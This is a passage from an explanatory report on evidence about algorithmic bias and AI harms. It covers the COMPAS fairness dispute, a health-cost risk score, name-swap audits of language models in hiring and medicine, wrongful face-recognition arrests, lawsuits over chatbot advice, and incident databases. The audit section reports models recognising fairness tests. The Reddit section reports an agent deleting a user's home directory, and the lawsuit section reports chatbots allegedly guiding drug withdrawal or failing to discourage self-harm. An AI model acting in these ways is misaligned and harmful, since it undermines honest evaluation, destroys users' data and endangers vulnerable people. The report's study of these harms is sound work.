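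A designer could remove the gap in false positives, but if the PPVs were also equal, the false negative rates would differ. If COMPAS still flagged 52% of the white defendants with a new arrest, it could flag only 32% of the Black defendants with one. The false negative rates would then be 48% for white defendants and 68% for Black defendants.

Chouldechova credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a related result, reached at the same time, that does not depend on a cut-off. They showed that when base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot give the two groups both the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not.

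The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple rule that gave every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty would differ between the groups by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were ten months and the minimum zero, Black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest would have served about two months more, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

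That rule is hypothetical, and ProPublica's error rates compare scores with arrests, not with judges' decisions. They show a disparity, but showing harm would also require evidence that the scores changed decisions. A 2018 study by Cowgill provides some evidence of this, finding an effect at the thresholds between risk categories.

### The error that everyone missed

The data ProPublica published became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. It contained a serious mistake that no one pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the mistake by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores.

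ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored by COMPAS after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out. ProPublica left out those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one, which raised the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The table shows Barenstein's corrections in percentages.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
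|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 44.8 | 44.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 28.0 | 27.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 63 | 55 | 59 | 49 |

The false positive rate could not change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and all 998 extra people had one. The false negative rate barely moved because their scores were much like those of the others with new arrests. But the positive predictive values fell sharply. On the corrected figures, about half of the people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest within two years.

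The mistake therefore had little effect on ProPublica's main finding but a larger one on the numbers Northpointe relied on. The gap between the groups' positive predictive values grew from four points to six. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both searched the data for faults, but they missed this one and repeated it in their own results. An economist with no stake in the dispute found it by checking the dates, which was possible because the data had been published.

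Dressel and Farid instead questioned whether COMPAS was any better than an untrained person. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that they recruited 400 people online, showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%.

This is a poor result for a commercial product, but overall accuracy is a crude measure. On Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS was right 66% of the time, and a rule that called everyone low risk would have been right 64% of the time without identifying anyone who reoffended. The participants were also not judges reading real case files. Flores and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than unaided professional judgement. If that holds for Broward County, removing COMPAS could make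 decisions about defendants less accurate and possibly more biased.

### Arrests and crimes

All of these analyses use a new arrest as a proxy for a new crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this builds racial disparities in policing into the measure of accuracy. There are reliable figures on whom the police arrest, but not on who commits crimes.

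If half of the defendants in each group reoffended, and the police arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones, the records would show base rates of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, as Barenstein's corrected data do. The true base rates would be equal, so the conflict that Chouldechova described would disappear, and many of the white "false positives" would be people who had reoffended without being caught. The Broward records cannot show whether this happened.

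Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also tried to isolate the effect of race on the score. They used three methods (reweighting, matching and grouping) to compare Black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method. The authors call these estimates causal, and they are more careful than a comparison of error rates, but they still depend on the data including everything relevant. The article lists socioeconomic status among its controls, but other researchers say it is missing from ProPublica's data.

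The article also claims that COMPAS worsens the bias in its training data, but this is less well supported. The claim assumes that Northpointe built COMPAS on the Broward records, whereas Barenstein notes that the company's development data and model are not public. The result may well hold for regression models fitted to the Broward records, but nobody outside the company can check whether it holds for COMPAS.

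In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) followed 8,690 defendants from their first release and measured how long they went without a new arrest, not only whether they had one within two years. Among those rated low risk, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants, and the gap became statistically detectable after about nine months. It remained when they compared people with the same score from 1 to 10. After they adjusted for other recorded characteristics, the rate of new arrests was 25% higher for Black defendants (95% confidence interval 9% to 43%). They found no gap among medium-risk or high-risk defendants, but the high-risk group included only 396 white defendants, so they could have missed a modest gap there.

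If arrests accurately reflect reoffending, this means that a low score understated Black defendants' risk, which is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint about COMPAS. Han and colleagues suggest that Black defendants may have had less access to housing, jobs and support after release, or that the police may have watched them more closely. The extra arrests would be a sign of real reoffending only under the first explanation.

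The two studies are compatible. One finds that Black defendants get higher scores than other people with similar records, and the other finds that Black defendants are arrested more often than white defendants with the same score. Both would be true if Black defendants faced a higher chance of arrest for reasons that neither the records nor the score fully captured.

In a third recent study, Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, estimated how much of the variation in new arrests each demographic trait could explain, using an assumed causal diagram. Age explained about 13%, race 5% and sex 3%. This evidence is less direct because it describes who had new arrests rather than how COMPAS scored them.

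### What is left of the dispute

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right because they measured different things. That is a fair description of their headline figures. Critics reproduced the gap in error rates that ProPublica found, and Barenstein's correction barely changed it. Northpointe was right that flagged defendants of both races were rearrested at broadly similar rates, though the rates were less similar than it thought.

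But both sides also made mistakes. The base rates and positive predictive values that everyone quoted in 2016 were too high. ProPublica's own figures contradicted its claim about white defendants with higher scores, and the gap it found in false positive rates was not enough to show that the formula treated Black defendants unfairly. Flores and colleagues showed that the score predicted arrests about equally well for both groups, but not that it was free of bias.

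More data from Broward County could not settle which measure ought to be equal. A defendant and a judge, like the tenant and the landlord, have reason to care about different measures, and choosing between them means deciding how to distribute mistakes. How closely arrests track crime is a factual question, but answering it requires evidence from outside the arrest records.

### When cost stood in for medical need

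In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in American health care and had records that let them trace its cause. Health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the score strongly affects who gets one.

The health-care algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to health care is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their care costs more. Black patients were therefore less likely to get a place than white patients with the same level of need. Statisticians call this label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome differs from the outcome that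 matters, and does so more for some groups than for others.

*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports the study's estimate that correcting the problem would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 places would shift from other patients to Black patients. These figures estimate what a corrected score would do and are not a count of patients whom a hospital later enrolled.

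Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause because they had the algorithm's real scores and the same patients' costs and health records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The disparity appeared when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness. The algorithm worked as designed, but its makers had chosen the wrong target by having it predict costs.

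An auditor with only the health-care algorithm's scores and the cost records would have passed it. Everyone who has studied COMPAS with ProPublica's data is in roughly the same position, because the data contain scores and arrests but no independent measure of crime. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS predicted arrests about equally well for both races, but the health-care algorithm also passes that kind of test. Good calibration therefore cannot rule out the same fault in COMPAS, though the comparison does not prove that COMPAS has it.

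Knowing the cause also suggested a remedy, to predict something closer to medical need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues went on to develop a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. It also notes their caution that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the results might not apply elsewhere. Health records are an imperfect measure of need too, because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. If the Black patients in the study saw doctors less often, they were sicker than their records showed, and the disparity was larger than Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

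## Changing one detail about a person and watching the output

Court and hospital records can show that a system treats two groups differently, but the people in those groups also differ in ways the records don't include. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a paired experiment. Correspondence tests use this design, with invented applicants who differ only in a name or another sign of group membership.

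Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested language models. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and found that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, with a callback rate of about 6.5% for Black-sounding names. It also cites a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

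Software is easier to test than an employer because an auditor can give a language model identical résumés under different names, in separate sessions, thousands of times. A recruiter who received two such résumés would be suspicious. But the auditor also has to make up the employer's part of the test, including the model's instructions and the question it is asked, and those choices can change the result.

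### Who sees an advertisement

Researchers first applied the idea online in studies of advertising. In a 2013 study of "arrest" advertisements, Latanya Sweeney varied the name entered in a search box. Two years later, Datta and colleagues simulated web users and found that the simulated women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs.

In later studies, researchers placed advertisements and counted who saw them. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, summarises two of these studies. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that women were under-represented in the audience for advertisements about science and technology careers, even though the targeting was gender-neutral. Imana and colleagues (2021) found that a platform's own optimisation can produce such gaps whatever audience the advertiser chooses.

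Counting how many men and women saw a job advertisement is weaker evidence about cause than varying a user's gender, because fewer women may have been online or other advertisers may have paid more to reach them. But the count measures what happened to real users, and those who never saw the advertisement would not know to complain.

### Ranking résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, put different first names on the résumés, and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. Testing each model on each occupation gave 27 tests for race. The table shows the percentage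 of tests in which one group did significantly better.

| Names and résumés | White names ahead | Black names ahead |
|---|---|---|
| White names more common, full résumé | 85.1 | 8.6 |
| White names more common, name and job title only | 62.9 | 33.3 |
| Names equally common, full résumé | 22.2 | 51.9 |

The first row shows the study's headline result. To imitate the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. The result reversed when the names were equally common. The models were apparently responding to how common a name was, and perhaps also to race.

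The first row is closer to what real applicants would face, since their names do differ in this way, but it is poor evidence that race itself drove the ranking. The percentages also show how often the gaps were statistically significant, not how large they were. With more than three million comparisons, even a small gap could be significant.

### Recommending whom to hire

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each, covering four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Eight language models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to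 White ones.

The pattern held when the team reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, but they ran those checks on only one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the supplemental material to the published version, which covers eleven models, the ratings translate into differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The gaps were largest when only top-rated applicants would be hired.

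Gao and colleagues ran a larger test on fourteen models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies and asked each model to decide in one word whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5 chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It made the same decision for both candidates in the other pairs, so its callback rate was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, higher for White names.

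Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. The other four models showed no clear difference between Black and White names. Most of the later models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 favoured men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias after a model's initial training first overshot and then moved closer to neutral. Gaebler and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). The explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly by comparing the same model before and after those efforts.

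The two teams also got opposite results from GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues date their version to May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, so OpenAI may have changed the model's behaviour in between. The tasks also differed: in one, the model gave a yes or no on a short profile, and in the other, it wrote a summary and gave several ratings based on a long application. Because Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, their evidence for a reversal after that year is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

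A model may rely more on a name when it has little other information. Wilson and Caliskan found larger gaps in selection rates when a résumé contained only a name and a job title. *What's in a Name?* (2024) used 42 prompt templates to ask models for advice about a named person and found that names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes. This result does not contradict Gaebler and colleagues' finding, because giving advice about a stranger is a different task from judging a teacher's full application.

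### Dialect and other signals

A person's dialect can also indicate race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave five models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. The models had to match the writers with adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences. They associated African American English with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality.

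Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that the pairs differed in more than dialect. The online workers who wrote the standard versions were instructed to correct punctuation and spell out abbreviations, and they also removed some swear words without being asked. A search for common swear words found more in the original tweet than in its "translation" in over 10% of pairs. Some of the measured prejudice may therefore be a reaction to swearing or informality. This weakens the claim that dialect alone caused the difference, but does not rule out an effect of dialect.

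Harvey and colleagues then tested a product in public use, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or said shoppers had asked, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five other dialects of English. Leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, caused many of the errors. Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 when a product question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" It failed 25 times out of 36 when the question omitted the verb, typically by searching for other jackets.

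The Rufus test is stronger evidence about quality of service than a test that asks for a hypothetical criminal sentence, because shoppers do ask such questions. It also points to a specific repair. But a program wrote the dialect versions, so the test shows how Rufus handled those sentences, not how often real speakers of those dialects got a bad answer.

Whether an audit finds racial bias in a model can depend on how it signals the user's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They indicated the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect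 and explicit labels often produced a larger one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the difference also depended on the signal.

They also measured how each signal shifted a model's answer to each question. When the type of signal was the same, the shifts for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. For users of the same race, the correlation between different types of signal was only 0.66. The type of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race it indicated did.

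Stating race outright does not solve the problem. *What's in a Name?* avoided doing so because GPT-4 often refused to answer or ignored the rest of the prompt. By contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that explicit labels were the main cause of the gaps in recruiters' scores in six open-weight models, which anyone can download. An auditor who uses only one signal could overestimate or underestimate the bias applicants would face.

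### When the answer changes anyway

Many audits report how often a model's answer changes when the person's race or sex changes. That figure means little on its own, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test of clinical software in which 8.7% of repeated requests led to a different action even though the prompt was the same. For caution about controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9%. An audit needs to compare its results with how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Auditors can also check whether the changes consistently favour one group, since random changes should not.

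Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of acute pain and 50 clinician-written cases. They varied race and sex through labels or names. None of the 1,386 differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Every difference in rated pain was small enough to rule out an effect of one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first part of the study, which covered four models, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients. The choice of model had a much larger effect than the patient's identity. For the same White male reference patient, the models recommended the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

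An auditor also needs the right comparison group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that one model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. Comparing only the Black-named résumé with the nameless one would have made this look like racial bias.

### Tests that the model recognises

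The format of the question could explain some of the disagreement. Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

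None of the 36 comparisons met the researchers' standard for significance, which they had made stricter because one or two would usually look significant by chance. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much above half a point. Black-named applicants may still have had a very small advantage in ratings. In lending and triage, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

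This finding and Gao and colleagues' could both be right. Only one model, Qwen3.5, appears in both studies, and Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their results over five models, which could hide a one-point gap in one of them. Both studies suggest that names have small effects on recent models in this kind of task.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether models noticed the test. When they submitted four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and in 89% of cases a model later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties between names don't show that the models were hiding a preference. The ties can't be used to measure bias, because identical applications give a model no reason to rank one above another.

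In a disguised version of the test, the applications also differed in quality, and the models' output identified it as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. This version produced the null result for ranking. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place. That is at least as large as any name effect in the study, though the margins of error overlap.

### From the signal to a person

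Even when changing a name clearly changes a model's output, race may not be the cause, because names also suggest class, age and foreignness. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between first names in fill-in-the-blank sentences and found that gender, age and popularity all affected the choices more than race did. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring, lending and triage, acknowledges that its Hispanic-coded names do not isolate race.

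Using many names per group, as Gaebler and colleagues did, guards against one unusual name distorting the result. But if most of the Black names also suggest a poorer background than the White ones, the audit can't show whether the software reacted to race or class. To separate the two, an auditor would have to vary signs of class independently of race, for example through addresses or hobbies. An applicant who loses a job because of her name is harmed either way, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the software.

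It is also unclear how closely these tests resemble real hiring. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas district did not use algorithms to assess applicants, and Gao and colleagues wrote their own instructions for an imaginary hiring manager. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, come closer to industry practice, since most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They tested an embedding-based ranking system of the kind recruiters use and found that changing sex, age, disability and other details shifted scores only within their chosen tolerance. But they used invented résumés for five jobs and did not vary race, and ManpowerGroup has an interest in the result.

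The résumé experiments show a disparity in a model's output, not a documented harm, because the applicants were invented and no employer turned them down. Finding people who lost an opportunity requires records of actual decisions, such as the roughly 497,000 entries from Barcelona's public employment agency that Galdón-Clavell analysed.

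## Incident reports and case histories

A case history, unlike a résumé experiment, starts with a victim and traces the harm back to the decisions behind it, including any that software made or influenced. Courts can order both sides to hand over documents, and official inquiries can obtain an agency's internal files. Journalists can't compel anyone to talk, but they often find the case first, and the editors of public incident databases rely heavily on news reports.

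How much a court file proves depends on how far the case has progressed. A complaint contains one side's allegations. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss the case, an American judge assumes for that ruling that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A settlement usually ends the case before a judge or jury decides what happened.

### An arrest after a face-recognition match

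ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested and jailed in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Face recognition software had matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

The software made the first mistake, but an arrest still required a human decision. Osorio's lawyers say that the police department in Florence, Kentucky, allows officers to treat a match only as a lead, and that the detective failed to verify the match properly. If they are right, the department had a rule requiring human checks, but it did not protect him.

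In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He ruled that the police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee woman, at gunpoint while she babysat four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

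CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years, while the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine. Both figures are minimums, because someone who never learns that software picked him out can't complain about it, and someone without an alibi may never clear his name. NIST's accuracy tests aren't enough to estimate the total, which also depends on how many searches police run and how often officers act on a match without checking it.

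### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, news of organised benefit fraud led politicians to demand tougher controls. The authority introduced a model that scored applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

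Parents lost money because of how officials responded to a high score, not because of the score itself. Officials stopped payments, demanded proof of every cost, and read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not show she had paid her small share of the bill might have to return the whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. Officials denied normal repayment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict reading until October 2019.

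Investigations could also start without the model. In one well-known group of cases, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency, and the authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it.

Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years piecing together what had happened. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

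This is much stronger evidence than an untested complaint, because the investigators had the authority's own files and the government accepted that it had wronged the parents. But it does not show how much of the harm the model caused. The harm also depended on a strict repayment rule, which would have ruined families picked out by fraud teams even without the model. Under a milder rule, a wrong flag would have meant some paperwork. An early official estimate of about 26,000 affected parents includes them regardless of how they came under suspicion, so it is not a count of people harmed by an algorithm.

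### A death after a chatbot's advice

Bowen Wan, a Chinese national with epilepsy, died in 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in California that October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for her to stop taking her anti-seizure drug. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they say she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

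Chat logs could show what ChatGPT told her. Whether withdrawal from the drug killed her is a difficult medical question, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medication. The parents' case is also weaker if she would have stopped taking the drug anyway. The alleged chain of causes includes her decision to stop and OpenAI's decisions about which medical requests ChatGPT should answer.

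It is even harder to establish the cause of a suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, so a long conversation before a suicide could be a symptom of that despair, a cause of the death, or both.

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026 and five recent private complaints. The eight states coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so their suits are not eight independent pieces of evidence. The same week, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

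Some older cases may never produce a finding on what caused the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a CNN report that Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Character.AI is now bankrupt, according to an October report, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

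### How databases turn reports into incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has collected reports of AI incidents since 2020. Its rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), require that an editor be able to identify a specific event, an AI system and a harm or near harm, supported by at least one source. The harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system.

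Under these rules, a chatbot's false answer does not count as an incident if nobody relies on it, but an invented legal citation does once a lawyer files it in court. A robot's dangerous movement is a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors file a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", a category for hazards, so an audit like Gender Shades would normally be an issue, not an incident.

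The database records allegations without any ruling on whether they are true, so an entry is not necessarily a documented harm. Editors attach every report of the same event to one incident, including later lawsuits and official findings. The COMPAS incident includes a rebuttal, ACSH's *ProPublica Is Wrong In Charging Racial Bias In An Algorithm* (2018). A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm can be a "variant" of an earlier one. Editors also tag who built the system, who used it and who was harmed.

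The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, the figure in the title of its director's talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

The database's growth partly reflects where its editors look. By the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), it added 101 incidents from August to October 2025. Atherton's figures for the next three quarters were 108, 109 and 148, the last covering May to July 2026. At least 15 of those 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to work back through Kosovo's local news. He had also searched Balkan news in the previous quarter. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest from June 2021, so a year's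 total can keep growing long after the year ends.

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents into ten groups. The largest were scams and impersonation, with 27, and political influence operations, with 25. Public-sector power and civil rights had 8, and economic, employment and pricing harms had 5, yet hiring and government decisions are among the main subjects of discrimination audits. A rejected job applicant may not know that software scored her, whereas a fake video of a politician is made for the public to see.

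The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a much larger list, with about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. It gathers news articles automatically and counts hazards as well as incidents. One entry from September is a warning about AI from China's minister of state security, which would not count as an incident under Atherton and McGregor's rules.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They then looked for individual cases among the results.

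| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD: individual cases | 1 | 3 |

The other entries were duplicates, safety tests and general stories about the problem. The OECD's raw totals rose nearly tenfold, mostly because of repeated coverage.

### Looking for harms on Reddit

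Most people who have a bad experience with AI never appear in a lawsuit or a news story. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) looks for them on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers, mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and left out comments because their comment data was incomplete. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, summarised them, and grouped the complaints into 12 categories and 47 narrower types.

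A post could fall into more than one category. General frustration was the most common, at 45% of posts, while errors and fabrications appeared in 16% and psychological distress in 14%. Complaints about AI agents that act on a user's behalf rose steeply in early 2026. In one case, an agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away.

The team also found about 8,500 posts grieving for a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. None of the expert lists of AI harms that the team reviewed had a direct equivalent of this grief. The posts also appeared within days, which is an advantage over a database that may take years to add a case.

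The totals are much less reliable. When two researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected, only 35 were about harm from AI. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts are not about such harm. The model also wrongly discarded one of 50 rejected posts, which would mean about 100,000 relevant posts among the 5.1 million it rejected. The published recall, the share of relevant posts that the model found, is 97%, but it comes from a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. Across the whole collection it would be closer to 80%, although a single error is too little evidence for a firm estimate.

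The team's choice of forums may also exaggerate growth. They took the 1,000 with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. A forum whose users had only recently started complaining about AI could qualify, while one whose users had lost interest would not. Rowe and colleagues also count serious anxiety as a harm, and they warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They fairly present the method as a way to find problems worth investigating.

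### The missing denominator

A single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and show which safeguard failed. It can't show how often the harm happens, and neither can a thousand cases without further information. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in some conversations, and that one case in ten reaches a database.

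| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 100 | 50 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

Reports and the number of people harmed have both doubled, but each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. If press interest had also raised the share of harms reported to 20%, the same 2,000 harms would have produced 400 reports in the second year. A reader who saw only the bottom row could not distinguish either situation from one in which the chatbot had become more dangerous.

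Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI incident reports had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That figure doesn't account for changes in how much people use AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this compares them only with other AI news, not with AI use.

Aviation has a better measure of safety than a count of incidents. It tracks deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues tried to produce a similar rate for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The estimated share of bad responses therefore fell from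 60% to 33%, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

The estimate shows how reports and risk can move in opposite directions, but the estimated fall in risk depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues took the company's rates of undesired answers in difficult conversations and assumed that they applied to all such conversations and to every other chatbot. They also assumed that the share of users having these conversations each week stayed at 0.15%. The drop from 60% to 33% is essentially OpenAI's reported improvement, averaged over the year. Mengesha and colleagues' uncertainty model gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that the danger per use was growing. Even if the estimate is right, the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds.

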